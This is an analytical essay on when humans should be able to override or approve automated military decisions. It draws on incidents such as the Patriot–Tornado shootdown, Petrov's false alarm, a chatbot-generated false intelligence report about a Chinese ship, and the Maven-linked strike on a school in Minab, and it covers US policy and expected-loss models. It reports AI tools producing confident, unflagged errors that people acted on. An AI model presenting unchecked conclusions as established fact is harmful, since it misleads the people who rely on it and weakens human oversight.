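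The crew could have justified a delay more easily than an override. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no direct access to the wider air picture, which would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. They had little information of their own to check the classification against, but the radar would soon have given them more.

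The aircraft's silence was also less informative than it looked. Coalition aircraft could identify themselves by an encrypted signal or by a simpler unencrypted code. The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure, and it did not answer the encrypted call. The battery could not check the unencrypted code because nobody had loaded the settings for it.

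The board listed "autonomous" operation as one of the causes, by which it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile. Cummings described the Patriot as a system with a ten-second veto, but the board reported that the crew had about a minute. It did not record what the computer would have done if they had not acted, so the default action in this engagement is uncertain.

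A more recent friendly-fire case shows how hard it can be to stop an engagement once it has begun. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting the first and missing the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A legal officer in the carrier group noticed friendly markings on what others had taken for a cruise missile, and soon afterwards someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

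Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. An order might have come too late for the first two jets, but the ship had also targeted a third as a possible threat. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The ship's captain had lost situational awareness, and his team was unable to help him regain it. People elsewhere in the group had the right information, but nobody gave an order based on it.

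### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the warning was false. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but Petrov later said that he contacted them and reported a malfunction. In both versions, he did not pass on the warning as real.

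Petrov later said that the system had reported only five missiles, whereas he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He also distrusted the system because it was new. A fault was therefore a much more likely explanation for the report than an attack. But ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out the launch, and by his own account he was not certain.

He had minutes to decide, because a missile from the United States would take roughly half an hour to arrive. Waiting for the radars before reporting anything would have used up time his superiors needed to respond to a real attack. By calling the warning false, he gave them an immediate judgement that later evidence could still have overturned.

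Admirers' claim that Petrov "saved the world" is disputed. He did not control any missiles, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. If so, a mistaken report would have set off further checks instead of a launch. Petrov's defenders can reply that leaders with only minutes to decide might have trusted an officer's confirmation. Nobody can test what those leaders would have done, and much of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own recollections years later.

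The case is still good evidence that a person can rightly reject a warning using general knowledge, even without new facts about the event. It is weaker evidence that his decision alone prevented a war.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran.

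According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

The report looked like documents that the officers who received it normally trusted, and nothing in its format showed that its central claim came from a chatbot. Unlike an officer on a warship, who knows that the word "hostile" comes from software, the people preparing to board the ship apparently did not know that they were acting on an AI system's conclusion, so they had no particular reason to question it.

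Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the error and stopped. The case shows that a late check can work, but CNN did not explain what led them to look again, so other commanders cannot tell from it which check to copy.

Some details are also less well supported than others. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources said that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board while aircraft were in the air. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and there is no public official inquiry to check the sources' account against.

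The published account does not suggest that the analyst had only seconds to read the manifest. It is less clear how long the boarding could have waited. The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. If the ship was about to reach a port, a long delay might have lost the chance to intercept it.

A boarding requires orders, so the formal default was to do nothing. But once crews were preparing and aircraft were flying, the operation would go ahead unless somebody stepped in to stop it, so in practice the arrangement had become closer to veto control.

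Keating calls the analyst's mistake a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but it depends on whether the analyst had evidence that should have raised doubts, which is unclear from CNN's account. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

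### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on officials involved in the investigation. They described a series of smaller failures and said no single decision was responsible for the strike.

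The casualty figures differ. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In April, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) gave a reported total of 168. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* put the number of children at around 120. Without a published official count, "more than 150 dead, most of them children" is the safest summary.

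The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. As of 21 September, the Pentagon had not released it, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

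Several claims about the strike are often run together, although the evidence for them varies.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, and officials involved in the inquiry confirm it |
| The building had visibly become a school | Commercial satellite images show separating walls by 2017 and play markings in 2018 |
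| The target data was out of date | US officials have said so |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials say so, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day | People involved in the inquiry say it "emerged" among the recommended targets after staff put it into Maven |
| An AI system first nominated the school | Nobody has shown this |

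Putting a site on a target list and ranking it for attack are separate steps. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets. Gupta, drawing on earlier reporting, recounts that a former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on target lists for years. Maven may have helped to raise the site's priority without having caused the original error.

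An analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main database for preparing targets. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, people reviewed the building again in later years, but the main database stayed the same. The old label would remain until somebody corrected it, so each later reviewer saw a military site unless they looked for evidence elsewhere.

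The final review was hurried because the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to check the first day's targets. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. But the building was stationary, so it did not create the time pressure of an incoming threat. Planners wanted to strike before Iran could respond, so leaving a real military target until the second day would have hurt the operation, but checking the building before the campaign began would have done very little harm.

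If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare each target with recent satellite images, twenty analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Some sites would have needed longer, and an image does not always show how people use a building. In this case, the walls and play markings were visible years earlier.

The Pentagon had cut staff in several civilian harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, but they were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the mistake.

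Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its defects. The staff may therefore have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the data had been checked. In experiments, this would count as an error of omission. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

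After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new check had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but an assessor would want to know how many bad targets the check misses and how often it raises false alarms. If it examines only data already in Maven, it would miss a note held in an unconnected system, like the one from 2019. Staff who expected Maven to catch old data before the change may now check even less themselves.

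### Lavender and the length of a review

The Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. Keating recounts that the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's selections early in the war, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Other accounts based on the same early reporting claimed that officers reviewed each target for only seconds.

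Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds is likely incorrect. Citing reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this argument in a footnote and say the details of the controversy are beyond the scope of their paper, so it is a reason for caution about the original claim but not a detailed refutation.

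Both accounts could be true, because they are partly about different things. One concerns how long an officer looked at each case, and the other how much error the commanders were willing to accept. If commanders had decided in advance to act on identifications that were right nine times out of ten, an officer might approve them quickly because the rules allowed it. Her speed would then reflect the commanders' policy as well as any excessive trust she had in the system.

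A longer review would help only if the officer could check a separate source. If she saw only Lavender's output, she could not identify its errors even with ten more minutes. The public accounts do not establish what each officer could see, how long the decision on each target could wait, or how often officers rejected a target. It is therefore unclear whether the main failure was the length of the review, the evidence available or the error rate that commanders accepted.

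### Where the missing fact was

The Vincennes crew erred by departing from correct data, while the Patriot crew and the analyst with the chatbot erred by trusting wrong conclusions. A general instruction to trust the system more might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would have been harmful in Kuwait, where the crew had already been trained to trust it.

In the cases with enough detail to compare, somebody or some record usually held a fact that pointed to the right decision.

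| Case | The useful fact | Where it was | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The aircraft was climbing | On a readout in front of an officer | Less than a minute for the captain's final decision |
| Tornado | A friendly aircraft was returning | In the wider air picture, which the battery could not see | About a minute |
| Petrov | Five missiles were too few for a first strike | In his own knowledge | Minutes |
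| Chinese ship | A chatbot had identified the cargo | With the analyst, but not apparent to those who acted on the report | Unknown, but long enough to prepare a boarding |
| Minab | The building had become a school | In satellite images and a separate database | Years to correct the record |

Lack of time was therefore not always the main problem. The Patriot crew probably needed a few more seconds of radar data, which a rule making them wait could have provided. On the Vincennes, a better display might have shown the captain the fact without any delay. In Minab, even an extra hour at the final step might have changed nothing if the reviewers had spent it looking at the same outdated record.

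These cases cannot show how often people use overrides well, because failures are much more likely to become public. A correct decision to hold fire often leaves nothing to investigate, since the airliner lands and nobody on board knows that a crew considered shooting it down. Suppose crews stop 99 of every 100 wrong recommendations. If every failure becomes public but only one of the 99 successes does, crews could appear to fail half the time.

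Some failures also stay hidden. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may never lead to an inquiry, and the attacker may record it as a success. Even Petrov's decision became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

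## Which decisions should keep an override: the rules and the dispute

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, took effect in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each use, so the judgement can be that of a commander who decided hours earlier where and when a system may fire.

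The directive's glossary does not define an appropriate level of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about autonomous weapons. The vagueness has a practical advantage, because a level of judgement that suits a target list would be impossible for a crew with 12 seconds to decide. But an assessor can hardly fail a design on the basis of such a vague phrase.

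The directive's rule on limits is more exact. A weapon must complete each engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. For example, if the warship's software has permission to fire within 30 km of the ship and the aircraft leaves that area, the software must stop or get the officer's input. The directive sets no minimum time for her to answer.

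### How the directive classifies a weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. Changing from consent control to veto control therefore makes a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous.

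| Arrangement | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The officer orders each launch | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| The ship fires at incoming missiles unless the officer stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required for defence against time-critical or mass attacks |
| The ship fires at incoming missiles and nobody can intervene | Autonomous | Required |
| Separate software ranks buildings for a headquarters | Probably not a weapon system | The directive does not apply |

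The senior review requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, as saying that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

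The exemption in the second row covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An incoming missile fits that description well, but a crewed aircraft also has people inside. A navy that wanted veto control against every unidentified aircraft would have a weaker claim to skip the review.

The last row leaves out much of the software that now recommends targets. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The argument for this is that a wrong entry on a target list can kill people just as a faulty missile can. But a broad definition could also bring map and logistics software into a review meant for weapons, so it would need careful limits. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours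 updating the existing definitions.

The Pentagon also has broader guidelines on responsible AI, which include monitoring systems in use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten can't represent more than 300. Still, a navy that does not monitor a system in use is unlikely to notice that its officers have stopped checking it.

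### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 original, described the 2023 version as the first major update since then, so yearly reviews would be a much faster pace.

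No revised directive appears to have become public. Military Times still cited the 2023 version when it covered a congressional hearing later in September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, does not mention a replacement. An unpublished replacement could still exist, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best guide to the rules, and outsiders cannot tell what the update changes.

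The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but sets no time limit for that action. A navy could arguably meet this definition by monitoring its software and correcting it after it shot down an airliner, even if the officer had no way to stop the launch.

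Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a recommendation from decision-support software. Gallego (2026) also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems so that they harmed allies, who could then close their bases or airspace to US forces.

The memorandum also rules out an override by the supplier. Contracts or other measures must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. This followed a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic maintained that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as coercive. Anthropic's concern about reliability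 may be sound, but letting a supplier disable a system remotely would add another way for a ship to lose its defences.

Congress could put a firmer rule into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. The provision is not binding unless the bill becomes law.

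### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to attack. Its April revision is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so public knowledge of it depends on a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a person initiates actions, with systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

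That is a move from level 5 to at least level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It is unclear from the passages Bloomberg quoted whether monitoring means that the officer can veto a launch during a countdown or only watch it.

The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but it does not order forces to field them. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tools their staff use.

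A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This commitment is stronger than any in Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after review, but its scope depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

### International and British rules

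The law of war contains the closest thing to a duty to override. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. A force bound by the protocol therefore needs a practical way to cancel an attack, which is an override, and to suspend one, which is a postponement. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires US forces to follow the law of war.

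The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. States that endorse it commit to training the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. They also commit to safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A state could meet both commitments and still give its officers too little time to apply their training.

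A United Nations expert group in Geneva has worked on a draft text about lethal autonomous weapons, and versions of it include measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The talks concern weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention, so they largely exclude software that only recommends a target to a person, even though automation bias may be a greater danger with such software. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and many campaigners want a legal requirement for "meaningful human control", a higher standard than the American one.

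The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have human involvement suited to the context, which can be real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. The policy explicitly allows an attack without a person watching at that moment. Like the American directive, it leaves the necessary level of involvement to be decided for each project.

### When the approval step loses the engagement

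Requiring an officer's approval can leave a ship worse off even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose 2% of the objects the software identifies as incoming missiles are friendly aircraft. The officer has 12 seconds to answer and runs out of time in 20% of encounters, but her answers are always right. The ship fires two interceptors together. As before, the loss is 300 for hitting a friendly aircraft and 100 for letting an attacker through.

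| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The ship fires and nobody can intervene | 14.8 |
| The ship fires unless the officer vetoes it | 10.0 |
| The ship fires only if the officer approves | 26.7 |

Consent control does worst because one missile in five arrives while she is still reading. It would be better than having no human step only if more than about 6% of the identifications were wrong.

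Veto control does best here, but only if the officer uses it well. If she blocks fire on more than about one in 15 of the real missiles she decides on, the ship would be safer without her veto. For an officer who catches only half the friendly aircraft, the limit is about one in 30. People who want to remove the human step from the fastest engagements can therefore accept that operators sometimes prevent disasters and still make their case by showing that operators also block slightly too many responses to real threats.

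The argument doesn't extend to every military decision. A commander who wants 1,000 strikes in a day has chosen that rate. He may have good reasons, such as hitting launchers before the enemy can use them, but he should have to give those reasons for the particular targets.

### Judgement on the spot

The case for following rules made beforehand starts from the claim that people tend to make worse decisions when hurried. A commander planning an operation has time to consult lawyers, test the rules in exercises and work out how they would apply in awkward cases, but an officer with 12 seconds to decide does not. Santoro extends this argument to novel situations, and the strongest version of it is that a rule made calmly will usually be better than an exception made in fear.

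The September hearing began with a case that supports the opposite conclusion. In 2004 Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader, was on patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, when he met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic in his face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

Following a rule to shoot at anyone firing a machine gun near a patrol would probably have killed them. Ellison had evidence that would be hard to write into a rule, and he needed only a moment to use it. But this is an example of judgement at its best, and nobody has counted the soldiers who misread a face and died, or who mistook fear for hostility. An officer looking at a track on a screen also can't see the person, as Ellison could, so she has less reason to trust a similar impression.

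A commander can also combine rules and judgement by setting the threshold and specifying which facts justify an exception, such as a known medical flight or a friendly aircraft reported by voice. The officer then only has to decide whether one of those facts is present.

### Approval without time or information

Several witnesses at the hearing before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress argued that a decision can be human in name only. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and stop it in time, and said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speeds make it hard to establish afterwards whether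 anyone really exercised judgement before a strike.

The experiments on hurried operators and the responsibility model support much of this, although an officer who rarely disagrees may be getting good recommendations.

People who accept the criticism can draw opposite conclusions from it. If approval takes six seconds and adds nothing, a navy could give the officer better information and more time, or it could openly remove the step. Mysyshyn's proposals are aimed at repairing the approval step. She wants tests under realistic time pressure that show whether operators can interrupt a system, and records that let investigators trace a decision. For the fastest missiles, such tests might show that the step can't be repaired.

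Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission not to focus only on how autonomous a system is. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions. A small change in the input can greatly change a statistical system's output. So an officer who has watched one handle 50 aircraft correctly may have less reason to trust it with a similar 51st than she would with older software.

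His questions also complicate the choice between consent and veto control. A veto over software that fails rarely and in known ways can offer more protection than an approval step over software that fails unpredictably. The approval step still determines what happens if the officer doesn't respond, but it doesn't help her tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### Limits on place, time and target type

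Commanders can make the human decision earlier, while there is still time to think. Boardman and McNeish support this for defences too fast for live supervision, and British policy and the American rule on engagement limits allow for it. For the warship, a commander might combine these limits.

| Limit | Permission to fire without approval | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Only within 30 km of the ship | A friendly helicopter coming back to land is inside the area |
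| Time | For one hour, unless the commander renews it | A ceasefire may begin after ten minutes |
| Target type | Only at objects flying at 600 metres a second or more, below 1 km | Some cruise missiles fly no faster than an airliner |

Together, they separate the ship's two hypothetical threats. The missile, flying low over the water at 750 metres a second, falls within the limits, while the unidentified aircraft, at 250, does not. No crewed aircraft flies as fast as the missile that close to the water. The commander has effectively decided in advance that a human will decide about the aircraft but not the missile.

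If the commander lowers the speed limit to include slow cruise missiles, it will also include airliners and friendly jets. Tight limits make mistakes like the one that destroyed the Tornado less likely, but they leave more attackers for the officer to handle.

Under Directive 3000.09, this kind of permission makes the weapon autonomous, because a general class of targets does not count as a group that an operator has selected. A supplier therefore can't describe a system as semi-autonomous just because a commander entered its target types in the settings.

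Limits set in advance also preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote them. Mysyshyn pointed out that AI would not correct a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly noted that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within a framework that people defined. Someone who did not write the limits should therefore review them, and the officer needs a quick way to narrow them when circumstances change. If the port tells her about a medical flight, she should be able to withdraw the permission along the flight's route without switching off the ship's defences.

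### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute depends on how often an operator knows something decisive that the system doesn't. Supporters of a human step can point to Petrov, or to Ellison in Kirkuk. Sceptics can reply that these cases are famous because they are unusual. In the missile example, an approval step is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 6%, so a navy that knew its actual error rate could settle much of the argument for that weapon.

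The public data don't exist, and without them both sides will go on arguing from examples. At the hearing, Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties should also cover any part AI played. In May, a Pentagon inspector general's review had found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and stopped funding a platform for data about it.

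People also disagree about how fast opponents will act. Physics leaves little doubt about how fast an incoming missile will arrive, but claims about future adversaries are forecasts, and the doctrine says only that they "may" make full autonomy necessary. An opponent who removes every human step could react faster but also make more mistakes. Gallego also warns that an opponent can exploit speed by tricking a system that fires before anyone checks. A fast enemy is therefore a reason to shorten the human step against missiles, but not necessarily elsewhere.

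Whether someone can undo an error matters as much as how likely the error is. A commander who wrongly postpones a strike on a warehouse can usually order it the next day, but nobody can reverse a strike on a school. This asymmetry favours holding fire when the target is fixed. It disappears when a ship's crew must decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, because they cannot undo a hit on their ship either.

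The remaining disagreement is about who is responsible for a mistake. US policy leaves responsibility with the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, and with their commanders. Klasing and Mysyshyn warn that the person who pressed the button may take the blame for a decision the software had largely made. Preset limits make it easier to identify the commander who chose them, but they may also let everyone claim to have followed the settings. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch noted that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate two of the 2026 incidents, which would at least let someone outside the chain of command examine the evidence.

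### An incoming missile and a planned strike

These points lead to different answers for different decisions.

| | Incoming missile | Planned strike on a building |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the time | The missile's speed | The commander's plan and the number of reviewers |
| What delay can lose | The ship | Usually little, unless surprise matters |
| Useful outside information | Mainly friendly movements | Recent images, public records, local reports |
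| Can the crew or staff correct a wrong hold? | No | Usually |
| Suitable arrangement | Preset limits, with a veto if there is time | Approval after a separate check |

Suppose 2% of the buildings on a target list are wrong, the same error rate as in the missile example, and a ten-minute check against separate evidence finds half of those errors. If striking the wrong building counts as a loss of 300, each check reduces the expected loss by 3. If letting a genuine target escape counts as a loss of 100, the check is worthwhile unless the delay lets more than about 3% of the genuine targets escape. A building won't move in ten minutes, whereas the missile officer's approval step let 20% of the attackers through.

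The check can also be quick. Targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. The school in Minab, for example, had its own website. Feldstein told the commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Such software can make overrides more likely by giving reviewers a reason to object, provided that staff don't treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid.

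Vehicles fall between these cases. If a vehicle is equally likely to leave at any moment, the ten-minute check is worthwhile only if such vehicles stay for more than about five and a half hours on average. If 10% of the targets are wrong, which is the highest rate reported for Lavender, the required average drops to about 55 minutes. A commander who doesn't know the error rate therefore can't tell whether a fleeting target justifies skipping the check.

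The unidentified aircraft is also an intermediate case, with a decision window of almost two minutes. Even if the officer misses the second-shot deadline in 30% of encounters, consent control has an expected loss only about 4 higher than veto control. A commander could reasonably accept that much extra risk so that the ship never fires on a possible airliner because an officer was distracted. At 55%, the rate for the officer with a long queue, the difference rises to 7. A commander who keeps the approval step should therefore limit how many tracks each officer judges.
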